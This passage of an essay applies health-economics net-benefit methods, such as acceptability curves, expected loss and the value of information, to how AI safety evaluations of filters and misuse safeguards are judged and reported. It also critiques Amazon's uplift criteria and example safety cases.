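
Here ΔE is the extra health a treatment provides, ΔC is its extra cost, and λ is the value of a unit of health. In *Cost-effectiveness of switching to S-1*, van Eekelen, Punt and colleagues (2026) studied people with advanced bowel cancer whose side effects forced them to change chemotherapy. For one group, switching to a combination including the drug S-1 cost €60,303 per additional year of healthy life, compared with the next best option. The Dutch government's threshold for serious conditions is €80,000 per year, so each additional year brought a net benefit of €19,697. For a group that had started on a different treatment, the cost was €92,551 per year, a net loss of €12,551 per year.

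Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. A blog post, *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, restates the reasoning that a health service can't avoid choosing, because rejecting a new treatment means keeping the old one. Keeping a worse treatment does as much damage as adopting one, so it shouldn't matter which treatment came first. A rule that keeps the old treatment until the new one reaches significance therefore gives up some health on average. According to *Exploring graphical approaches to assess the impact of an additional trial*, NICE, which evaluates treatments in the United Kingdom, bases adoption on net benefit, not significance.

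In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) give the example of a statistician who has to catch a train. One bus reaches the station on time in 70% of cases and another in 67%. The difference is far from statistically significant (P = 0.6), but the statistician should still take the first bus. They also show how much benefit patients could lose under a significance rule, using a hypothetical model for deciding which men need a prostate biopsy. The model would spare a net 9 men in every 100 the procedure. Yet at one threshold within the range doctors might reasonably use, even a study of 250,000 patients would be unlikely to show a significant net benefit.

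The same argument applies to safeguards. Suppose a test of a filter is inconclusive. A developer who demands significant evidence before changing the filter's setting will leave it on or off, whichever it already was, so the same data can lead to either decision depending on the starting point.

Vickers and colleagues still want good statistical evidence that a model predicts anything before anyone compares its net benefit. They also assume that the decision can't wait, as when a patient is already in the clinic. An AI developer can often delay a release, so the comparison should include waiting as an option. Waiting is especially valuable before an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights.

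### Acceptability curves

People often disagree about λ, so the cost-effectiveness acceptability curve plots the probability of a positive net benefit against λ. For the maternity-care programme in Burkina Faso, Hounton and Newlands found that this probability rose from zero to 98% as the value of one more birth in a health facility rose from 150 to 180 international dollars (a unit that adjusts for local prices). The curve was steep because the study had almost 89,000 records. Their study of a health insurance scheme, *Applying the net-benefit framework for assessing cost-effectiveness of interventions* (2012), had about 1,300 households and a more gradual curve. The probability was below 30% if one more household using health services was worth less than $920, and above 99% if it was worth more than $1,600.

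A single curve can hide differences between groups. If an additional birth in a facility is worth 360 international dollars, the maternity programme's regression results imply that the probability of net benefit is about 24% for households more than 5 km from a facility and over 99% for closer households. (The paper's text swaps the two groups.) Similarly, a filter on biology questions could be worthwhile for the general public but harmful for biologists.

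An AI evaluator can make the same kind of table, with the cost of a blocked legitimate request as the disputed value. Take an invented filter that prevents about $10,000 of harm a month from ordinary misuse, with a posterior standard deviation of $4,000. There is also a 10% probability that it stops a rare and serious kind of attack, which would save another $100,000 a month on average. It blocks about 10,000 legitimate requests a month, with a standard deviation of 2,000. This code works in thousands:

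```
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng()
n = 1000000
harm = rng.normal(10, 4, n) + 100 * (rng.random(n) < 0.1)
blocked = rng.normal(10, 2, n)
for w in [0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3]:
    nb = harm - w * blocked
    print(w, nb.mean(), (nb > 0).mean())
```

| Cost of one blocked legitimate request | Expected net benefit per month | Probability of net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20,000 | 99% |
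| $0.50 | $15,000 | 90% |
| $1.00 | $10,000 | 55% |
| $1.50 | $5,000 | 24% |
| $2.00 | $0 | 13% |
| $3.00 | −$10,000 | 10% |

The probability falls as the disputed value rises because that value is now a cost. If a blocked request costs $1.50, the filter probably does more harm than good, but its expected net benefit is $5,000 a month. A rule that required a probability above 50% would reject the filter at any cost above about $1.06, while a rule based on expected value would accept it up to $2.

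The option most likely to be best may not have the highest expected net benefit. For this reason, *Representing uncertainty* (Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher, 2001) proposed a cost-effectiveness frontier. At each value of λ, the frontier shows only the probability that the option with the highest expected net benefit is best. *Optimal Cost Effectiveness Decisions* (Barton, Briggs and Fenwick) likewise concludes that acceptability curves can represent uncertainty but should not determine the choice.

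When there are many options, the one with the highest expected net benefit can have a low probability of being the best. Wolff, Qendri and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty*, reanalysed a comparison of 37 breast cancer screening strategies. For some values of λ, the strategy with the highest expected net benefit had less than a 20% probability of being the best, because the probability was split among similar strategies. An evaluator who compares dozens of slightly different filter settings would have the same problem.

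Groot Koerkamp, Hunink and colleagues (2007) object in *Limitations of acceptability curves for presenting uncertainty in cost-effectiveness analysis* that acceptability curves do not separate the size of a benefit from the precision of its estimate. A filter with an estimated net benefit of $1 and a standard error of $1 has the same 84% probability of net benefit as one with an estimated net benefit of $1,000 and a standard error of $1,000. They recommend reporting credible intervals and the value of further information instead.

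### When the expected value is hard to trust

Expected values are unstable when one case dominates. The hypothetical filter's value depends heavily on the 10% probability that it stops the serious attack. If that probability is 5% instead, the break-even cost of a blocked request falls from $2.00 to $1.50. If it is 1%, the break-even cost falls to $1.10.

The probability of net benefit is much steadier than the expected net benefit. At $1.50 per blocked request, changing the 10% to 5% lowers the expected net benefit from $5,000 to zero, but the probability of net benefit only from 24% to 20%. This is not much of an advantage, since the probability is steady only because it ignores how much harm the attack would do. It seems better to keep the expected value, report the break-even cost and name the assumption it depends on.

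The decision can also depend on the prior. For the twelve scenarios, the expected net benefit was 3.0 under the flat prior and 0.8 under the sceptical one. Both are positive, so the safeguard is worthwhile under either prior if the scores include everything relevant. But if they leave out a running cost of 1 unit per scenario, it is worthwhile only under the flat prior.

Decision makers may also rightly give a catastrophe more weight than its average cost. A company that could absorb ten separate losses of $100,000 might not survive a single loss of $1 million, and a society can't recover from some disasters. The simplest solution is to include the extra weight in the calculation, where other people can see it and dispute it. If the filter's owner doubles the weight given to harm from the serious attack, the break-even cost of a blocked request rises from $2 to $3.

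*Handling Uncertainty in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Sendi, Matter-Walstra and Schwenkglenks, 2021) suggests instead using a ratio, the expected net benefit divided by the typical size of shortfalls below a benchmark. One of its examples is a breast cancer drug that costs about 301,000 Swiss francs per additional year of healthy life. Expected value favours adding the drug to the older treatment when λ, the value placed on such a year, is above that figure. Under the ratio, the answer depended on the benchmark: with one, the older treatment alone was always better, while with two others, adding the drug became preferable when λ was above 363,000 francs or above 209,600 francs.

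The ratio also works poorly for safeguards against disasters. If the benchmark is an option's own average, a small chance of a very good result raises that average, and ordinary results then count as shortfalls. The hypothetical filter would score worse because it might stop the serious attack. Giving catastrophe an explicit weight seems clearer.

### Expected loss and the value of more testing

The probability of net benefit is more useful for deciding whether to keep testing. Fenwick, O'Brien and Briggs (2004) explain in *Cost-effectiveness acceptability curves* that one minus this probability is the chance that adopting the option is a mistake. Combining that chance with the size of the resulting loss gives the value of avoiding the mistake.

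The expected loss of an option is the average amount by which it falls short of whichever option is truly best. If the choice is between switching a safeguard on and leaving it off, and Δ is its true average net benefit, then

expected loss of switching on = average of max(0, −Δ)

expected loss of leaving off = average of max(0, Δ)

For the safeguard with a 95% chance of gaining 1 unit and a 5% chance of losing 100, the expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5 if it is turned on and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 if it is left off, so it should stay off. The option with the lowest expected loss always has the highest expected net benefit, but expected loss also shows how much benefit could be lost, on average, by choosing the wrong option. In the screening comparison, Wolff and colleagues found that the second-best strategy was at most €250 worse on average, so choosing between the top two mattered little.

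*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the value of further information as

expected loss now − expected loss after the new information

Perfect information would reduce the expected loss to zero. For the safeguard above, that is worth 0.95 units a month, so no test could be worth more.

For the invented filter with blocked requests at $1.50 each, perfect information is worth about $4,900 a month. Nearly all of that value comes from learning whether the filter stops the serious attack. A test that settled this would have a 10% chance of showing that the filter works and gains $95,000 a month. Otherwise, the filter's expected net benefit would be −$5,000 a month, and the company would switch it off. The expected net benefit with the test is 0.1 × $95,000 = $9,500 a month, compared with $5,000 without it, so the test is worth $4,500 a month. Counting the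 blocked legitimate requests perfectly would probably be easier, but it would be worth only about $60 a month.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a red team can find out whether the filter stops the serious attack, but gets the wrong answer 20% of the time in either case. The company keeps the filter on only if the red team reports that it works, so the expected result is

0.1 × 0.8 × $95,000 − 0.9 × 0.2 × $5,000 = $6,700

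This is $1,700 a month better than having no test, or $20,400 over a year. The exercise is worth buying for $15,000 but not for $30,000. Health economists subtract the cost of a study from the value of its information and call the result the expected net benefit of sampling. Vervaart's *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* provides a method for using it to judge whether the current evidence is good enough.

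These calculations can also show when to stop testing. If blocked requests cost only $0.50 each, perfect information is worth about $200 a month. Vickers and colleagues warn that people often call for further research to avoid making a decision, as happened with tobacco restrictions.

As a simpler guide, Vickers and colleagues suggest that a probability close to 100% leaves little doubt, while one just above 50% means more research is needed. This guide works reasonably well for symmetric distributions but can fail for lopsided ones. For example, among the costs in the filter's table, perfect information is worth the most at $2 per blocked request, about $9,100 a month, even though the 13% probability of net benefit there looks like a fairly settled case against the filter.

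### Amazon's criteria for uplift

Gupta and colleagues used a threshold rule in Amazon's study of whether AI helps non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Their main criterion, "material uplift", requires an increase on at least one measure of plan quality. The increase must be statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter when there are many comparisons, and it must be at least 10% of the measure's range, such as 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Both conditions must hold for people who wrote a plan with AI from the start and for people who used AI to revise an existing plan.

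Only the radiological plans met this criterion. In the chemical domain, AI improved the operational side of revised plans but provided no technical uplift. A criterion based on expert-level instruction would have given a different result, because in every domain experts rated the instruction in at least 19% of the AI-assisted plans as expert-level.

Requiring a minimum size is sensible, but the significance test compares the effect with zero rather than with 10 points. Suppose 45 people have AI and 92 don't (the group sizes in the chemical domain), scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the test is corrected for 20 comparisons. An observed increase of 12 points would pass and one of 8 would fail. With a flat prior, the probability that the true increase exceeds 10 points is 71% in the first case and 29% in the second. The labels "material uplift" and "no material uplift" exaggerate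 the difference between these results.

The rule can also miss real dangers. Under the same assumptions, a true increase of exactly 10 points would reach significance on a given measure only about 39% of the time, and the increase has to appear in both comparisons. Using many measures gives more chances to detect an increase, but an inconclusive result still counts as no material uplift. The 10% threshold is the same for every domain, even though some attacks could kill far more people than others. A rule based on expected harm would require less evidence of uplift where the possible harm is greater.

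The correction does limit false alarms across the many measures, and the researchers fixed the rule in advance. Amazon also applied the rule more cautiously than its wording requires, adding protections where results met or approached the thresholds and then repeating the tests.

### A safety case based on expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a hypothetical developer turns red-team results into an estimate of expected harm. The developer may release the model only if the harm it adds is below a set threshold.

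Red-team members try to get the model to fulfil a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each success takes. An attacker who spends three weeks evading safeguards for every five weeks of useful help will get only as far in eight weeks as they would have in five weeks with an unprotected model. Experts estimate how much time attackers are willing to spend and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. The expected harm per year is then

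attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The developer calculates this with and without the AI model, and the difference is the harm the model adds.

Suppose there are 10 attempts a year and a success does 1,000 units of damage. The average chance of success is 0.5% without the AI model, 3% with an unprotected model and 0.7% with a model whose safeguards hold. The expected harm is then 50, 300 and 70 units, so the model adds 20 units if the safeguards hold and 250 if they fail. If the developer is 80% sure that they will hold, the expected added harm is

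0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 250 = 66

The added harm has an 80% probability of being below a threshold of 50, but the expected added harm is above 50. The developer would need to be at least 87% sure that the safeguards will hold.

This approach handles inconclusive evidence better than a significance test, because a poorly tested safeguard leaves a larger chance of failure in the calculation. But unlike Amazon's rule, it needs estimates of the number of attempts and the damage they would do, which no red-team exercise can supply. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that developers can make all of them conservative.

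The developer also keeps testing after release and must correct any safeguard problem within a month. In one simulation, the risk exceeds the threshold three months after someone discovers a method that defeats the safeguards for every request, so a month is fast enough. A month would be too slow if an attacker could cause great harm within days, and Clymer and colleagues do not solve that problem.

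They also warn that overly conservative estimates could amount to "crying wolf". If a developer doubles its estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage to be on the safe side, the estimated harm is eight times as high. An estimate like that can show that a risk is acceptably low, but it is not an expected value, so comparing it with a realistic estimate of a model's benefits would bias the decision against release.

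## Write the result so that readers understand it

Most published AI evaluations leave out information that readers would need to judge a probability of net benefit. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 sets of results on whether AI hiring tools treat groups of people fairly. Of these, 21 (75%) had only point estimates, three had a measure of variability for some results, and four had one for every result. The studies come from a survey published in 2025, so newer work may be better.

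Developers' safety reports have similar gaps. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. All three developers used a version of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for it. Google DeepMind left out human experts' scores, which the other two included. None of the developers said which results would have changed its conclusions.

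Even when researchers report a probability, readers may not know what it refers to. Wilson and colleagues reanalysed a test in which a language model ranked the résumés of equally qualified white and Black men. They divided the lower group's selection rate by the higher group's, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. The average ratio was 0.763, with a 95% interval from 0.759 to 0.768. A common legal rule counts a ratio below 0.8 as discrimination, and 55% of the screenings fell below that threshold, but only 21% fell below a threshold of 0.667. Wilson and colleagues suggest describing the chance of harm as between about 20% and 57%.

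That range combines the answers to two questions, one for each threshold, and both answers are shares of cases. The interval is narrow, so the probability that the *average* ratio is below the threshold is practically 100% for 0.8 and practically zero for 0.667. Readers could take "the chance of harm" to mean any of these four numbers.

### What the reporting standards require

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. A developer has to give an interval or another measure of uncertainty and, for full credit, state the number of test runs. The developer should also say which results would have changed its conclusion and whether it registered that interpretation in advance. STREAM offers only preliminary guidance on uplift trials.

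Its sample wording has a weakness when used for small evaluations. It describes ten runs through a whole benchmark, with an average score of 47.3% and a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Variation between the ten runs would produce almost exactly this interval, so it shows how much the score changes when a model answers the same questions again, but not how much it would change with different questions. A reader could easily mistake the ten runs for ten independent cases.

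*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the most detailed advice for uplift trials. It recommends reporting every effect in its original units and as a standardised effect size, with a 95% confidence interval and an exact p-value. Its significance level is 0.005, which researchers may relax for direct replications and very large registered trials. It recommends describing evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of "significant" or "non-significant". It also advises researchers to set a threshold for practical importance in advance and to check whether the result depends on a few influential observations.

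In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to collect published scores and flag missing information. Among 101,955 results, they found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The field for a link to an advance plan was always empty, although some plans may exist without a link.

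One of the system's warnings appears when two organisations' scores for the same model differ by more than 5%, but this threshold doesn't account for sampling error. If two organisations each made 100 independent attempts at a task with a true success rate of 50%, chance alone would put their scores more than five percentage points apart about 44% of the time.

STREAM's criteria, the 33 guidelines for trials and the four types of warning in Evaluation Cards don't include a probability of benefit, so an evaluator who wants to report one has to add it to what these standards require. Wilson and colleagues come closest to recommending it. They note that risk scientists often favour subjective probabilities, including Bayesian ones, and advise analysts to say whether the knowledge behind a probability is strong, moderate or weak. For a test with a dozen hand-picked scenarios, that knowledge would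 usually be weak.

### Do readers lose trust when they see uncertainty?

Some evaluators may leave out the uncertainty because they fear it will make them look incompetent. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one experiment, 1,122 participants read a short text containing a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Some saw only the number, some also saw a range, and some also read that the number could be "somewhat higher or lower".

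The vague sentence reduced trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations. The range reduced it by 0.17, which was not statistically significant. Across all four experiments, the reductions were 0.55 for the vague sentence and 0.15 for the range. The researchers then ran a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. Some read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others also saw a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the number seem less certain but had no significant effect on trust in the number or in the statisticians. A follow-up paper, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, likewise advises against replacing a range with a general statement that the number is uncertain.

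These findings are reassuring, but they concern ranges around official statistics, not probabilities of benefit. They also suggest that a range may not tell readers much by itself. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, it did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. An evaluator should therefore explain a wide interval in words, for example by saying that both a serious harm and a large benefit remain plausible.

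Single words are not a good substitute for numbers. Adding "estimated" did not make people see a number as more uncertain. Van der Bles and colleagues also cite many earlier studies showing that people mean considerably different things by "likely" and "unlikely". For the twelve scenarios, three methods gave probabilities of 69%, 80% and 90%, and "likely" could describe any of them. An evaluator who uses the word should put the number next to it.

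### Error bars and exaggerated benefits

A precise estimate of an average can make a treatment look much more reliable than it is. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) asked people to imagine competing for 250 "Ice Dollars", which would go to whoever slid a boulder further across the ice. Participants could rent a special boulder that travelled 104 metres on average, compared with 100 metres for the standard one. Individual slides had a standard deviation of about 15 metres, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

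Some participants saw a chart with 95% confidence intervals for the two averages. Others saw prediction intervals, which cover 95% of individual slides and are much wider. Among people who passed an attention check and whose caption described only the intervals in their chart, the results were:

| What the chart showed | Average estimate of the chance of winning | Average amount people would pay |
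|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals for the averages | 86% | 80 |
| Prediction intervals for individual slides | 67% | 50 |
| Correct answer | 57% | 17.5 |

The chart of the averages used 1,000 simulated slides of each boulder, which made it practically certain that the special boulder was better on average. People seem to have applied some of that certainty to a single contest. Describing both kinds of interval in the caption helped, but people who saw confidence intervals were still willing to pay 72 Ice Dollars, compared with 54 for people who saw the other kind. Zhang, Heck and colleagues found in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* that experts make the same mistake.

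A confidence interval for an average shows the uncertainty in that average, but not how much individual cases vary. A small evaluation can show both by plotting every case as a dot and drawing the interval on the same axis. Hofman and colleagues found that stretching the axis to cover individual outcomes made readers exaggerate the effect less, but showing the outcomes themselves helped more.

Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, tested four kinds of uncertainty chart with and without the average marked. Marking the average slightly biased people's judgements of effect size and their decisions. This bias seems acceptable when the average is the target quantity, as long as the chart also shows the individual cases.

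### A minimum report

A report on a small evaluation should give at least the following, in this order:

1. The target quantity. State the population of cases, the comparison and the outcome, and say which direction is better for safety. Name the version of the test as well. Reed and colleagues note that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on an easier version of the virology test, but 44% and 35% on a harder one.
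2. The number of independent cases, and how the evaluator chose them. "Forty attackers, who made 1,000 attempts" is much more informative than "1,000 attempts".
3. The estimate with its interval, in the original units. For success-or-failure results, include the counts so that readers can repeat the calculation. A red-team campaign with no successes needs an upper bound on the success rate.
4. The probability of any benefit and the probability of a benefit that matters. Include the words "on average" and round to whole percentages.
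5. The model and the prior, with the probabilities under at least one other reasonable prior.
6. The result without the largest case. If leaving out one genuine case moves the probability of net benefit across 50%, give the break-even share instead of a single probability.
7. What the evaluator planned in advance. Link to the dated plan and label anything added later.

The probability comes fourth because readers need the earlier items to interpret it. When no case dominates, the statement might read: "Given these 60 scenarios and a sceptical prior, there is a 78% probability that the safeguard does more good than harm on average, and a 45% probability that its average net benefit exceeds 2."

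### Two summaries of the same twelve scores

A developer could summarise the test of the invented safeguard like this:

> The new safeguard is 80% likely to work. In testing, it produced an average net benefit of 3.0.

Both numbers are arithmetically correct, but the summary is misleading. A sound version is longer:

> This test was meant to estimate the safeguard's average net benefit, compared with no safeguard, over the attacks that users will meet in the next six months. Net benefit is the harm avoided minus 0.5 units for each hour of blocked work, so values above zero are good. The evaluator chose 12 scenarios by hand. The average net benefit was 3.0, with a 95% interval from −4.4 to 10.4, so both a substantial net harm and a large net benefit remain plausible. The safeguard did more good than harm in 4 of the 12. One scenario scored 40, and a second grader confirmed the score. With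 it, a bell-curve model with a flat prior gives an 80% probability that the average is above zero and a 61% probability that it is above 2, the smallest benefit that matters. Without it, the average is −0.36 and the probabilities are 19% and less than 0.1%. The test does not settle whether the safeguard helps on average. If the other scenarios are typical, the average is above zero when more than about one attack in 111 resembles the one that scored 40, and above 2 when more than about one in 17 does. The evaluator set the scoring rule and the threshold of 2 before the test, but chose the model and prior afterwards.

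The word "work" had to be removed because it could refer to the average, the next attack or most of the scenarios, and the 80% is only about the average.

The sound version replaces "in testing" with the number of scenarios and how the evaluator chose them. Without these details, a reader might imagine hundreds of attacks drawn from real use. The interval shows how imprecise the average of 3.0 is, and the words after it help readers who can't judge whether it is wide.

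The 80% now appears beside the 19%, because the choice between them depends on one scenario. The break-even shares replace both as the main result. They also show how much the threshold matters, since such attacks must be more than six times as common to produce a benefit of 2 as to produce one just above zero.

Readers learn from the last sentence that the evaluator could have picked the model to get a favourable answer. Without that sentence, they could assume that the whole analysis was planned in advance.

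Many people will read only the headline, so it has to be sound as well. A fair headline would be "Safeguard's average benefit in 12 tests depends on one large success."

### Signs of a misused probability

A reviewer can often spot a problem without access to the data. These signs don't prove that a result is wrong, but each one calls for an explanation:

- The report gives a probability that something "works" or is "safe" without defining the word, or gives a probability of a "positive effect" without saying whether positive means safer.
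- The percentage is a simple fraction of the number of cases, such as 75% in a test with 12 scenarios. It may be the share of cases that benefited.
- The probability contradicts the interval. If both come from the same model, a standard 95% credible interval lies entirely above zero only when the probability of net benefit is above 97.5%.
- The probability doesn't match the estimate and there is no mention of a prior. With a flat prior and a bell curve, the standard error is about a quarter of the width of the 95% interval. An estimate of 6 with an interval from −2 to 14 implies a standard error of about 4 and a probability of about 93%. If the report says 80%, the analyst must have used a different model or prior.
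- A bootstrap gives a probability between about 63% and 70%, and one case is much larger than the rest. The number may mostly be the chance that a resample includes that case.
- The sample size is a number of attempts, and the number of attackers or scenarios is missing.
- The threshold for a benefit that matters first appears in the results, or the only probability comes from a pooled model that the analyst added later.
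- The report treats a count of significant tests as a probability. Wilson and colleagues cite a finding that language models significantly preferred résumés with white names in 85.1% of tests. They interpret this as an 85.1% chance that white candidates would rank higher. But whether a test reaches significance depends partly on how much data it has, so the percentage could change even if the models' behaviour did not.

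### The risk of a new cutoff

The main objection to reporting a probability of net benefit is that people will treat it like a p-value. With a flat prior and a bell curve, a probability above 97.5% is the same result as a favourable two-sided p-value below 0.05. A company that calls every safeguard above 97.5% "effective" and the rest "ineffective" is still running a significance test. Better labels may not prevent this, since the guidelines that reject "significant" and "non-significant" still set a threshold of 0.005.

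This objection is partly right. An 80% probability is likely harder to mistake for "no effect" than a p-value of 0.39, but the experiments on ranges and charts did not test that. Some readers will look for a pass mark whatever number they see.

The best reply is that somebody often has to make a yes-or-no decision, and a probability of benefit can be compared with a cutoff based on the consequences. Let *p* be the probability of net benefit, *G* the average gain if the safeguard is beneficial and *L* the average loss if it is harmful. The expected net benefit is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive when

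*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

The cutoff is 50% if the possible gain and loss are equally large, 90% if the loss would be nine times the gain, and 10% if the gain would be nine times the loss. No single cutoff could suit all three safeguards. You can't use a p-value in this formula unless it happens to match a posterior probability.

The formula also shows that readers need some idea of *G* and *L* to use the probability, so a report should not give it alone. Reporting the probability of a benefit large enough to matter also helps. For the colorectal cancer drug, the probability of any benefit was 98%, but the probability of a benefit that large was 8%. Applying a single pass mark to both gives opposite answers, so readers have to decide how large a benefit is needed.

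If there is room for only one result, the estimate with its interval is a better choice than the probability of net benefit. Readers can work out the approximate probability from the estimate and interval under a flat prior, but they can't work out either of those from the probability.
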